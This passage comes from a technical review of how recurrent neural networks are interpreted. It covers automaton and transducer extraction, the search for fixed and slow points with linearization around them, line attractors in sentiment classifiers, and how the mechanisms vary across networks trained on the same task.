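The difference affects which languages the networks recognize. One example is the language of strings that begin with a^n b^n, for some n of at least 1, and continue in any way. An LSTM can detect that the counts match and store the result. To show that a QRNN can't, Merrill and colleagues compare a^j b^j a^j b^j a^j b^j with the string obtained by moving one b from the first block of b's to the second. Only the original is in the language. If j is much larger than the QRNN's window, both strings contain the same windows equally often, so the QRNN makes the same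 additions in a different order. Any counters that it resets also end up equal, because the two strings share a long ending. The QRNN therefore reaches the same final state on both strings, so no output layer can accept one and reject the other.

They then trained ordinary networks on strings of 64 symbols. In a corrected version of the experiments, a one-layer QRNN did worse than an LSTM or a two-layer QRNN on this language, as the theory predicts. In the other test language, the numbers of a's and b's had to differ by less than five. A saturated one-layer QRNN with a linear output can't recognize this language, yet the trained one reached 100% accuracy at 64 symbols. As the test strings got longer, its accuracy fell sooner than that of the other networks. The theory predicted generalization to longer strings better here than it predicted what a network could learn at its training length.

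### What saturation leaves out

Merrill acknowledges that trained networks can learn strategies that the saturated version rules out. Two one-unit maps from earlier sections show that scaling the weights can either remove or add memory.

In the unit with x → σ(−3x + 1.5), the size of the swings around 0.5 depends on how many symbols the unit has read. The saturated unit alternates between 0 and 1, so it retains only whether that number is odd or even. Saturation therefore removes the mechanism Wiles and Elman's network used to count, as well as every fractal encoding.

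The unit x → σ(3.8(x − 0.5)) gradually loses the difference between any two states, whereas the saturated unit keeps 0 and 1 apart forever. An SRN whose states drift can thus have a saturated version that works perfectly. Likewise, a saturated LSTM counts without leaks, but El-Naggar and colleagues found saturated gates in only a few of their trained LSTMs.

The approximation is better if training pushes the units toward saturation, and noise can have this effect. Merrill reports that noise seemed to make the excluded strategies harder to learn. But the hierarchy describes what networks can do with weights of a certain kind, and gradient descent may not find such weights.

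### Extracting transducers from real data

Most extraction experiments used artificial languages. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, applied the approach to real words. A finite-state transducer is an automaton that also writes output on each transition, so it can turn a verb and its grammatical tags into an inflected form. They built transducers in five steps:

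1. Align the characters of each input and output, so that every input symbol has a piece of output.
2. Train an SRN to predict the next piece of output from its hidden state and the next input symbol.
3. Record the hidden states on the training words and on additional artificial inputs, and cluster them with k-means.
4. Keep the most common transition for each cluster and symbol. If several conflicting transitions are common, split the cluster with a classifier, much as Weiss and colleagues do.
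5. Minimize the resulting transducer.

They also penalized large singular values in the weight matrices to encourage attracting fixed points. This fits the earlier condition for contraction, but a network that contracts too strongly would lose information about the tags at the start of the word before reaching its end.

On inflection in 21 of 22 languages, all but Swahili, the extracted transducers beat two older algorithms that learn directly from the word pairs. Their median accuracy was about 80%, compared with about 95% for transducers that linguistics students wrote by hand, spending about 40 hours on each. The extracted transducers were also much larger. The one for Cebuano had 280 states, while the equally accurate hand-written one had 30.

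Results were worse for converting spelling to pronunciation, with accuracies from 6% in Korean to 60% in Romanian. The sound of a letter often depends on what follows, as with the c in "cat" and "cent", but the network reads from left to right and must produce its output before it reads the next letter. Ginn and colleagues suggest delaying the output or using a network that reads in both directions. Their method did best in four of seven languages on modernizing historical spellings.

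### Extraction from transformers

Automata are harder to extract from transformers, because transformers don't compress the past into a state of fixed size. A recurrent network's hidden state determines its response to any continuation, so clustering these states can produce an automaton. A transformer attends to all earlier positions, so its activations at the latest position are generally not enough to determine its response. L\* would still work in principle, since it needs only answers to queries, but the search for counterexamples would have to use something other than a partition of recurrent states.

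Saturated analysis only partly characterizes this memory. In the limit of large weights, attention averages over the positions whose keys best match the query. Merrill and colleagues proved that a single attention layer without position information needs memory proportional to log n, because counts of each symbol are sufficient. More layers or unlimited position information might raise this to n. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) still listed the memory of saturated transformers as an open question.

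According to Ginn and colleagues, attempts by Adriaensen and Maene and by Zhang and colleagues to infer automata from transformers have had mixed success, and it is unclear whether transformers can learn regular languages robustly. If a transformer gives correct answers only up to some string length, an automaton that fits those answers may be wrong about longer strings, as with the recurrent networks whose states drift.

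## Finding fixed points and linearizing around them

Automaton extraction replaces a network's continuous state space with a table. Another approach keeps the continuous space and describes how the state moves near a few well-chosen points. The counting studies of the 1990s did this for networks with two hidden units, where a researcher can find the fixed points on a plot. That is impossible with hundreds of units, so *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013) finds them by numerical minimization.

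### Minimizing the speed

Their networks run in continuous time. In the basic version, the state x follows the differential equation

dx/dt = F(x) = −x + W tanh(x) + V u + b

where u is the input, W and V hold the recurrent and input weights, and b holds the biases. A fixed point is a state with F(x) = 0. Since F depends on u, the input has to stay constant during the search. Sussillo and Barak define

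q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

The length of F(x) is the speed at which the state moves, so q is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. For a network that runs in discrete steps, with input map f, the change f(x) − x replaces F(x), so q(x) = ½ |f(x) − x|².

The method has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on its task and pick several hundred of the states it visits.
2. Hold the input at a constant value, often zero.
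3. From each of these states, minimize q by changing the state itself. The weights stay as they are.
4. Keep the end points where q is practically zero (fixed points) or below a chosen cutoff (slow points), and remove duplicates.
5. Compute the Jacobian at each point and find its eigenvalues.

| | Continuous time | Discrete time |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | −I + W D, where D holds the slopes of tanh at x | derivatives of f at x |
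| A displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue has | a negative real part | an absolute value below 1 |
| A displacement keeps its size and direction if the eigenvalue is | 0 | 1 |

Running the network forward finds stable fixed points, and running it backward finds points that repel in every direction. Neither finds saddles, but minimizing q does, because it moves the state toward lower speed instead of along the network's path. For the unit x → σ(10x − 5) from the first section, running the network forward from 0.45 leads to the stable point at 0.007, but minimizing q from 0.45 leads to the unstable point at 0.5. The minimization reaches 0.5 from any start between about 0.29 and 0.71.

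### Why a slow point can be enough

Near a chosen state x*, a displacement δ changes the motion as follows:

F(x* + δ) ≈ F(x*) + J δ + (terms of order δ²)

The linear term J δ describes the motion well if it is larger than both the constant F(x*) and the higher-order terms. At a fixed point, the constant is zero, so δ only has to be small. At a slow point, δ must also be large enough for the linear term to exceed the constant.

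Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a system of two variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

If a is negative, there are two fixed points. They merge at a = 0, in a saddle-node bifurcation like those that create attractors during training. For positive a there is no fixed point, but the speed still has a minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), which they call a ghost. The eigenvalues there are 0 and −2. (The article gives the second as −√2, but its matrix gives −2.)

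When a = 0.01, the linear term dominates across the slow direction for displacements between about 0.0035 and 4, and these displacements shrink by a factor of e every half unit of time. Along the slow direction the linear term is zero, so the drift comes from the small constant. The state takes roughly 60 units of time to pass the ghost. If a task lasts only five units, the network can use this point much like a true fixed point.

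J typically has a zero eigenvalue at such minima. The gradient of q is JᵀF, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J, so it can vanish at a nonzero F only if J has an eigenvalue of zero. The state can still move quickly there. With a = 10, the example still has a local minimum of q, but the state passes it at a speed of about 7. A search that keeps every minimum would include this one, even though it isn't evidence of memory.

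The cutoff for q therefore matters, but there is no standard value. *JEDI* (2026), which fits recurrent networks to neural recordings, used 10^(−15) for a network trained on a memory task and 10^(−9) for recordings from the motor cortex. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used 10^(−10), but left out the factor ½ in q. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) divides q by the number of units, so the same cutoff allows a higher speed in a larger network. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) gives a more meaningful test, which is whether the constant term is much smaller than the linear term for the displacements that actually occur.

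### Three bits of memory

The first of Sussillo and Barak's trained networks is a 3-bit flip-flop. Each of its three inputs is usually 0, with an occasional pulse of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs, so the network needs eight memory states. The network had 1,000 units with random connections, and training changed only the output weights. This also changed the network's dynamics, because the outputs fed back into it.

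Sussillo and Barak sent the network through all 24 transitions that flip one bit and minimized q from 600 of the states along the way, with the input at zero. They found 26 fixed points:

| Fixed points | Unstable directions | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | the memory states |
| 16 | 1 | saddles between memory states |
| 2 | 4 | none apparent |

At the eight stable points every small displacement shrinks, so the network holds its three bits until the next pulse. A saddle attracts the state in 999 directions and repels it in one. The attracting directions form part of the boundary between two memory states, and the network settles into one or the other depending on which side of the boundary its state is on. A pulse flips a bit by pushing the state across this boundary.

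To test this, Sussillo and Barak gradually raised the size of one pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectories passed closer to the saddle, until they ended in the new memory state. The saddle thus indicates how large a pulse has to be to switch the memory. In normal transitions, a full-sized pulse can push the network across the boundary between memory states far from the saddle. The fixed points describe only what happens after the pulse, because the network follows different dynamics while the input is on.

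Only 12 pairs of memory states differ in a single bit, so the network has more saddles than it needs, an arrangement nobody designed. Sussillo and Barak note that two memory states can have more than one saddle between them.

### A sine wave with an adjustable frequency

The second network had 200 units and one constant input, which set which of 51 sine waves the network should produce. The frequencies ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per second. Here the search had to include the input, because each input value gives the network different dynamics and fixed points.

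For 47 of the frequencies there was exactly one fixed point, inside the loop that the state traced. The four slowest oscillations each had a second fixed point outside the loop, which Sussillo and Barak set aside. At all 51 central points, two directions were unstable and 198 were stable. The unstable pair had complex eigenvalues

λ = α ± iω

which make a displacement rotate at ω radians per second while it grows in proportion to e^(αt). The value of ω closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases. The mechanism follows from this: the input moves the fixed point to a place where the Jacobian produces the right rotation speed, and the stable directions keep the state near the plane of rotation.

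The match is impressive because the state stays far from the fixed point throughout. But the linear system can't explain why the network's output keeps an amplitude of 1, since its spirals grow forever when α is above zero. The flattening of the tanh curve, which the linearization leaves out, has to limit that growth. Sussillo and Barak checked the approximation and found that the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one on every trajectory. A quadratic term up to half the size of the linear one is still substantial, so I would trust the linear approximation for the frequency but not for the size or stability of the loop.

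### A moving average on a plane of slow points

The third network had 100 units and received pulses with random values between −1 and 1, at intervals of 5 to 30 seconds. After each pulse it had to output the average of the last two values, which required it to remember two continuous values.

An ideal solution is a plane attractor, a two-dimensional surface on which every point is fixed. One coordinate can store the last pulse and the other the pulse before it. The trained network only approximated this. The search found a surface of slow points, each with two eigenvalues close to zero and 98 directions that decayed quickly. The state therefore falls onto the surface and then barely moves. A new pulse moves it to another place on the surface that represents the new pair of values.

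The search also found two points where q was about 10^(−21). Sussillo and Barak treat them as fixed points, while acknowledging that they could be ghosts. One attracts nearby states along the surface, and the other is a saddle. They control where the state would drift over a very long time, but this hardly matters in a trial of 30 seconds. The speed at a slow point is √(2q), so the drift is easy to estimate if we assume that the speed stays constant:

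| q | Speed per second | Distance in 30 seconds | Distance in 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−4) | 0.014 | 0.42 | 14 |
| 10^(−7) | 0.00045 | 0.013 | 0.45 |
| 10^(−10) | 0.000014 | 0.0004 | 0.014 |

Sussillo and Barak used the loosest cutoff only to draw the surface. For their main test of the linear description, they took 2,000 points with q just below 10^(−10). They simulated the full network during each one-second pulse, then replaced it for 20 seconds with the linear system around the closest slow point, switching points as the state moved.

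The linear version stored the new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067, or a typical error of about 0.08. It was less accurate at moving the previous pulse into the older position, with a mean squared error of 0.074 and a typical error of about 0.27, which is large for pulses between −1 and 1. The linear systems reproduce the mechanism only roughly, and the test leaves out the period during the pulse, when the state moves fastest.

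They also added random noise to the recurrent weights. Almost any small change to the weights makes some points on an exact plane of fixed points start to move. When the noise was strong enough to make the output drift visibly, the surface of slow points stayed in about the same place, though its points became faster. The average squared error stayed below 0.01. A search restricted to exact fixed points would have missed most of this structure.

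### Errors that build up between fixed points

*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) describes two problems with replacing a network by its linearizations around fixed points. The search returns a list of points but doesn't specify which one to use for a given state, and the closest may not be the best. Small errors also accumulate until the linear trajectory diverges from the network's. Researchers had therefore often predicted only one step at a time, restarting from the network's true state after each step, which is a much easier test because errors can't accumulate.

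The Hartman-Grobman theorem guarantees that a network behaves like its linearization in some neighborhood of a fixed point, provided that no eigenvalue lies exactly on the border between growth and decay. Networks that store continuous values need eigenvalues close to this border. According to Smith and colleagues, this has not caused major trouble in practice.

One method trains the network and its linear description together. A second network receives the current state and outputs a point to linearize around. Extra terms in the training loss push this point toward a fixed point and keep the linear trajectory close to the real one. On a version of the 3-bit task, with a GRU of 100 units, the linear system ran through entire trials with much less error than the standard method made when predicting single steps.

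However, the joint training changed the network, which now had eight fixed points with two or three eigenvalues very close to 1, unlike the GRU trained in the usual way. The same change occurred when joint training started from that GRU's weights. On another task, adding up one of two noisy inputs, the fixed points stayed much the same. The method is therefore a good way to obtain a network that linear systems describe well, but it may not explain one that is already trained.

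### What was new in 2013

Researchers had used fixed points and eigenvalues to study recurrent networks long before this. In the late 1980s, Ottaway, Simard and Ballard's *Fixed Point Analysis for Recurrent Networks* used eigenvalues to show that a training method could fail because it assumed the network would settle to a stable point. The analysis of a^n b^n, which found a stable point for a and a saddle for b, used the same linear algebra as the flip-flop study. Rodriguez and Wiles describe that saddle as a transition between the two halves of the string, while the saddle in the flip-flop network marks a boundary.

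Even slow points had a precedent in the 1995 report on a^n b^n, which gave one network's eigenvalue at such a point.

The 2013 article cites none of the 1990s studies of counting, automata or networks that process formal languages, though it does cite a paper from that decade on why long-term dependencies are hard to learn. Smith, Sussillo and colleagues later cited both Casey's theorem and the 1999 analysis of the counting network.

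Sussillo and Barak introduced a search that works in hundreds of dimensions and finds saddles as well as attractors. They also made slow points a regular object of study, gave conditions for when linearizing around them makes sense, and showed that a network can use a whole surface of them. Their work let researchers analyze networks of the size they trained. Software then made the method routine. Golub and Sussillo released the toolkit *FixedPointFinder* in 2018. It now works with both TensorFlow and PyTorch, and *JEDI* used a modified version.

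### When the input keeps changing

Holding the input constant suits the flip-flop, whose inputs are mostly zero, and the sine-wave network, whose input never changes. It suits a network that reads a different symbol at every step less well. One remedy is to linearize in the input too. If x* is a fixed point for the input u*, then in discrete time

x(t) − x* ≈ J (x(t−1) − x*) + K (u(t) − u*)

where K holds the derivatives of the next state with respect to the input. This works for inputs close to u*, but a strong pulse can take the state outside the region where the approximation holds.

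Another possibility is to find a new fixed point at every step. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) does this for the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies images over a series of steps. The conditions change from one step to the next, so the fixed point moves, and the network's state lags one step behind it. Over 128 images, the state was on average 41.4 away from the current fixed point but only 5.9 from the previous one. Measuring only the distance to the current fixed point would therefore suggest that the state was far from equilibrium, although the previous fixed point explains its position well.

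Classifying fixed points by their eigenvalues can miss temporary growth. In the same network, all the eigenvalues were below 1 in absolute value, so the fixed points were stable, yet a single step could still increase some displacements. The matrix with rows (0.5, 5) and (0, 0.5) has the same property. Both its eigenvalues are 0.5, but it takes the displacement (0, 1) to (5, 0.5) and then to (5, 0.25), after which the displacement decays toward zero. If a task lasts only a few steps, this temporary growth can matter more than the eventual decay.

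### Missed points and exact searches

Minimizing q from many starting states is not guaranteed to find every fixed point. In *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, Katz and Reggia (2016) instead choose a direction and follow a curve of states whose next change is parallel to it. The set of all such states includes every fixed point, because the change at a fixed point is zero, which counts as parallel to any direction. In one 64-unit network, their method found 694 fixed points that an existing solver missed, but the solver found 476 that theirs missed, perhaps because the set can consist of several separate curves.

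Sussillo and Barak start from states the network visits, which makes the points they find more likely to be relevant to the task. But a network may never go near its fixed points. In *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023) calculated where the fixed points lie in a standard model of a chaotic random network, and found that the fixed points and the network's activity occupy separate shells of the state space. Even a complete list of fixed points would be little help in describing the motion close to the activity in such a network.

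Networks of ReLU units allow an exact search, because their maps are linear within each region where the same units are switched on. A single unit is enough to show how it works:

z → 0.5z − max(z, 0) + 1

For negative z the map is 0.5z + 1, whose fixed point is 2. But 2 is positive, so this rule doesn't apply there, and the fixed point is "virtual". For positive z the map is −0.5z + 1, whose fixed point is 2/3. Since 2/3 is positive, this fixed point is real. Its slope of −0.5 makes it stable.

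With M units there are 2^M regions, or about a million for 20 units. Eisenmann and colleagues' algorithm, SCYFI, avoids checking them all. It solves the equation for a random region, and if the solution is virtual, it next tries the region that contains that solution, as in the example. After a success or too many failures, it restarts from another random region. SCYFI can also find cycles by solving the equation for several steps at once, whereas minimizing q for a single step finds only points. In the network that Eisenmann and colleagues trained on a rodent's neuron, the spikes corresponded to a stable cycle of 39 states. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) adapts the search for fixed points to continuous time.

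Each point SCYFI returns is exact, but it may miss some if the search stops too early. In experiments, SCYFI needed far fewer attempts than an exhaustive search. But the proof that it takes at most linear time requires weights so small that the map is a contraction. Such a network has only one fixed point, and running the network would find it.

In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) give a method that is guaranteed to find every fixed point of a piecewise-linear network whose weight matrix has a low rank R. The state of such a network moves in only R dimensions, however many units there are. With R = 2 it moves in a plane, and each ReLU unit divides this plane with one straight line. The lines from 100 units divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, compared with 2^100 (about 10^30) regions in the full state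 space. A computer can easily solve the fixed-point equation in each of the 5,051 regions.

An exact search returns only states that don't move at all. If a piecewise-linear network stored its moving average on a similar surface of slow points, the search might find the two fixed points but miss the rest of the surface, which holds the memory.

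## Fixed-point analysis of text and memory networks, compared with automata

Sussillo and Barak tried their fixed-point search on small artificial tasks such as the 3-bit flip-flop. Other researchers then applied it to networks that classify ordinary text, where the input changes with every word and nobody knows the correct algorithm in advance.

### A line that holds the sentiment so far

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained networks to classify text as positive or negative. They used 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, and 11,855 film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. On each dataset they trained SRNs, LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate networks (a simpler gated design), then analyzed the most accurate network of each type.

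The main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in its states, while an untrained LSTM's states varied in many more. With the input held at zero, the search found about 500 slow points, which lay along a single curve. At each point, perturbations in nearly all directions decayed quickly, but one direction had an eigenvalue very close to 1.

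An eigenvalue λ corresponds to a time constant of 1/|ln |λ||, the number of words it takes a displacement to shrink to 37% of its original size. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two about 100. Over the 175 words of an average Yelp review, a displacement keeps 84% of its size in the slowest direction and 17% in the next two.

This arrangement is an approximate line attractor. The state quickly falls onto the line and then hardly moves along it until an informative word arrives. In the linear approximation, a word with input vector x, read k steps before the end, changes the final state by about

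λ₁^k · (ℓ₁ᵀ K x) · r₁

Here λ₁ is the eigenvalue close to 1, and K holds the input derivatives. The score ℓ₁ᵀKx, where ℓ₁ is the left eigenvector, measures the lasting part of a word's effect. This part moves the state along the right eigenvector r₁, which pointed along the line. Positive and negative words had scores of opposite sign, and neutral words had scores near zero. Since λ₁ is nearly 1, a word counts about the same wherever it appears, so the network essentially adds up the scores of the words.

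### How well the line explains the network

When the researchers linearized the LSTM around the nearest slow point and predicted one step ahead, the error was about 10% of the size of the state. These errors accumulated over a whole review, so the linearized LSTM classified much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so the task itself needs little nonlinearity.

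A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, gives another check on the adding-up account:

| Accuracy | Bag of words | SRN | Update-gate | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

The researchers note that the gated networks scored a few percentage points higher than the bag-of-words model, and suggest that some undiscovered mechanism handles phrases like "not bad". Only the Yelp results clearly support this. On IMDB, the bag-of-words model beat all four networks. The line attractor was not quite universal, since the SRN trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation.

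A follow-up study, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for the missing mechanism and found that a modifier such as "not" moves the state off the line in additional directions, which changes the effect of the next words. In an artificial version of the task, "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. The trained network still had a line of slow points, with the modifiers' temporary effects added on top.

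### More than two classes

Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, found that a network classifying text into three topics keeps two running totals. Two are enough because only the differences between the three topics' totals affect the choice. For example, totals of 5, 3 and 2 lead to the same choice as totals of 6, 4 and 3. In general, N classes have N − 1 independent differences.

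They first tested this with an artificial language that had one evidence word per class and one neutral word. For up to ten classes, more than 95% of the variation in the states lay in N − 1 dimensions. The slow points formed a simplex, the shape that generalizes the triangle, with one corner for each class. Networks trained on real text had similar shapes:

| Task | Shape of the slow points | What the position records |
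|---|---|---|
| news articles, 3 topics | triangle | relative evidence for each topic |
| news articles, 4 topics | tetrahedron | relative evidence for each topic |
| reviews, 3 or 5 stars | part of a plane | sentiment and its intensity |
| 2 emotions, each present or absent | square | separate evidence for each emotion |

The trained networks represented star ratings on a plane, although an ordered scale might seem to need only a line. One "horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars. An artificial task that scored words by both sentiment and intensity reproduced the plane, but one that scored sentiment alone did not.

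Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions from a table of how often each word occurs in each class. They applied a singular value decomposition, which finds how many independent patterns the table contains. The number also depended on training, since a strong penalty on large weights reduced it and a weak one could increase it. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) discusses the line and the simplex for networks that identify what a user wants.

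### What networks trained on the same task share

The text studies analyzed a small number of networks for each task. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. They combined four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four weight-penalty strengths, and trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts. The tasks were the 3-bit flip-flop, generating a sine wave with an adjustable frequency, and context-dependent integration, in which the network adds up one of two noisy inputs and ignores the other.

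One of the two comparisons measured how well a linear transformation could match the activity of two networks given the same inputs. By this measure, the networks grouped by architecture and activation function. In one example, a trained tanh network resembled two untrained networks more than it resembled a trained ReLU network. Similar activity is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute in the same way.

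The other comparison used fixed points. For the flip-flop, the researchers started each network slightly away from each of its fixed points, 100 times per point, and recorded which fixed point it reached. They drew the results as a graph, with fixed points as nodes and arrows labeled with the probability of moving from one to another. The graphs were very similar across architectures. A typical network had eight stable points and saddles with one, two or three unstable directions. Three separate copies of the one-unit memory x → σ(10x − 5) would have the same structure. Each copy has two stable points and one unstable point, so the three together have 27 fixed points: 8 stable, 12 with one unstable direction, 6 with two and 1 with three.

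The sine-wave networks used the same mechanism as Sussillo and Barak's networks. The integration networks had lines of slow points. SRNs integrated using one eigenvalue near 1, while gated networks spread the integration over many eigenvalues.

The arrangement of fixed points was not completely universal, since it still varied with the activation function on the integration task. The method also couldn't compare networks with different numbers of fixed points. The researchers therefore left out networks with an unusual number, which made up less than 10% of the total but were the most likely to have learned a different solution.

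### Several solutions to one task

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found much more variety. They trained 400 SRNs on each of three tasks, using the same procedure from different random starts. In one task, the network receives two pulses, called Ready and Set, between 20 and 50 steps apart, and must respond the same interval after Set.

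Some networks timed the two intervals along separate paths through the state space. Others timed both along a single path that led to a response. Ready started the state along this path, and Set moved it back to an earlier point. The two kinds performed equally well on the training intervals. When Set came later than in training, however, single-path networks could respond before it arrived, while some separate-path networks waited in a limit cycle.

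Turner and colleagues summarized each network as a graph. Each node is a region of states with the same output and the same past and future in terms of inputs, much like an automaton state. Four graphs described 93% of the 400 networks. The most common graph among GRUs occurred in none of the SRNs.

Turner and colleagues also trained networks on context-dependent integration, and these networks differed from one another only in degree, as in the universality study. They suggest that such tasks leave little freedom because they require an informative output at every step, whereas their other tasks required one only at the end. In their simplest example, a two-unit network starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) ten time units later. Some of the trained networks stopped at a fixed point near the target, some circled past it, and others passed through it once and then decayed to zero. The two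 studies are compatible, since they mostly used different tasks and only Turner and colleagues tested inputs well outside the training range.

### Why exact line attractors are fragile

An exact line attractor requires an eigenvalue of exactly 0 in continuous time. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two units that inhibit each other:

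dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − w x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − w x₁)

With w = 1, every point on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is fixed, so the memory can hold infinitely many values. The eigenvalue along the segment is w − 1, which is 0 here. With w = 0.99 it is −0.01, and the state slowly moves to a single stable point in the middle, so the memory can hold only one value. With w = 1.01 it is +0.01, the middle point becomes a saddle, and the state slowly moves to one end or the other, so the memory can hold two values.

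Over a short time, though, little changes. With w = 1.01, a displacement from the middle grows by only about 10% in ten time units. Ságodi and colleagues apply a theorem of Fenichel's that makes this general. Suppose a bounded continuous attractor pulls in nearby states quickly from all sides. A sufficiently small, smooth change to the dynamics then leaves a surface of the same shape close to the original, which still attracts nearby states. States on this surface may now move, but only slowly. If v is the highest speed on it, the average error of the stored value after time t is at most

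v · t

In the example with w = 1.01, v is about 0.007, so after ten time units the average error is at most 0.07. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports speeds of about 0.0001 to 0.001 in networks whose units scale down one another's activity.

Ságodi and colleagues also trained SRNs, LSTMs and GRUs to remember an angle, with noise added to their states. All the solutions had a slow surface of the expected shape. Most were rings on which stable points alternated with saddles, and a few stored the angle in limit cycles. Networks with similar errors over the 256 training steps could differ widely in error later. For example, on a ring with eight evenly spaced stable points and saddles halfway between them, each stored angle eventually moves to the nearest stable point, with an average error of 11°, and with 16 stable points the average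 error is half as large.

### What decides the memory mechanism

If several mechanisms can solve a task, training details may determine which one a network learns. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained more than 35,000 networks to report a cue after a delay. The networks delayed their response either by passing slow points or by moving around a limit cycle. Longer delays and higher learning rates favored limit cycles. When the task also required no output after the response, the networks learned limit cycles almost exclusively.

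A small model shows why long delays are hard to learn. The model outputs 0 during the first half of a sine wave's cycle and 1 during the second half, and training adjusts the wave's frequency r. For a delay of T steps, the best r is 1/(2T). If the response lasts R steps and r falls below 1/(2(T + R)), the wave never reaches its second half during the trial, and the gradient is zero. With R = 5 and T = 100, the best frequency is only 0.00024 above this zero-gradient region. Doubling the delay reduces the gap to 0.00006, so training needs much smaller steps. In Kurtkaya and colleagues' model of slow points, the largest workable learning rate falls even faster as the delay grows.

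In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied linear networks that must reproduce a number after a delay. For long delays, the solution with the smallest weights stores the number along a single direction that barely decays, much like a line attractor. The networks with the lowest activity instead pass the number along a chain of directions and amplify it just before the readout, which makes them more sensitive to noise. Gradient descent from small initial weights leads to the small-weight solution. Training methods may therefore partly explain why trained networks have so many line attractors.

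### Reduced models of the whole motion

Linearization describes the motion around one point at a time. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a curved surface that passes through a fixed point and attracts nearby states, together with a polynomial equation for the motion on that surface. For a 100-unit network performing a version of context-dependent integration, one equation of degree five was enough.

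Earlier work had explained this network as a line attractor. In the reduced model without sensory input, the slow points are states that gradually approach a single stable point. With input, there are two stable points, one for each choice, and an unstable point between them. The input shifts the unstable point and so determines which stable point attracts the starting state.

A 256-unit network that remembers an angle had a ring of states along which it moved slowly, with only one stable and one unstable fixed point, joined by two paths. All remembered angles would eventually drift to the stable point, but slowly enough for the network to respond correctly within a trial.

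Marraffa and colleagues object that the usual search depends on an arbitrary cutoff for slow points and that linearization is valid only around true fixed points. The second objection is too strong because Sussillo and Barak gave conditions under which the linear term dominates at a slow point. The new method also requires the user to choose how many dimensions the surface should have.

### The flip-flop as an automaton

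The flip-flop's eight stable points correspond to the eight states of a finite automaton. If at most one pulse arrives at a time, there are seven input symbols (no pulse, or a positive or negative pulse on one of three inputs), so the automaton's transition table has 56 entries. The table is correct for strings of any length, as long as the pulses have their normal size and the network has time to settle between them.

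The graph from the universality study has the same eight stable points, but its arrows show where the network goes from each fixed point without input, so a stable point has an arrow only to itself. In the automaton, the arrows show which state each pulse leads to.

The automaton does not show how a pulse flips a bit. The unit x → σ(10x − 5 + p), where p is the size of the pulse at the current step, stores one bit. The bit starts at its low value, 0.007.

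| Pulses | States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| one of size 8 | 0.956, 0.990, 0.993 | flips |
| one of size 5 | 0.518, 0.545, 0.610, 0.751, 0.925 | flips slowly |
| one of size 4 | 0.283, 0.103, 0.018, 0.008 | returns |
| two of size 4 in a row | 0.283, 0.862, 0.974, 0.991 | flips |

The unstable point at 0.5 explains all four rows. A pulse flips the bit if it carries the state past 0.5, and the state changes slowly if it lands near that point. A two-state automaton cannot describe the pulses of size 4, because one such pulse leaves the bit unchanged but two in a row flip it. The automaton would need extra states for a bit that is still recovering from a pulse.

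### The line attractor as an automaton

Suppose a network classifies reviews by adding a score for each word to a total z, and labels a review positive if z is above 0. If every informative word adds 1 or −1, an automaton that distinguishes all totals from −100 to 100 needs 201 states. No finite automaton is correct for reviews of every length, because the total can grow without limit, as the count does in a^n b^n. The 201-state automaton's table lists hundreds of transitions, all of which follow from the rule that each word adds its score.

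Real words have scores of many sizes, which causes another problem. After extraction divides the line into cells, the same word can lead from one cell to two different cells. The usual remedy, according to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), is to keep the more frequent transition. Suppose z lies between −10 and 10, the states are spread evenly within each cell, and a mildly positive word adds 0.3. Ten such words raise the network's total by 3.

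| Cell width | Automaton states | Most frequent move for the word | Total change after ten words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | none | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40 | one cell | 5 |
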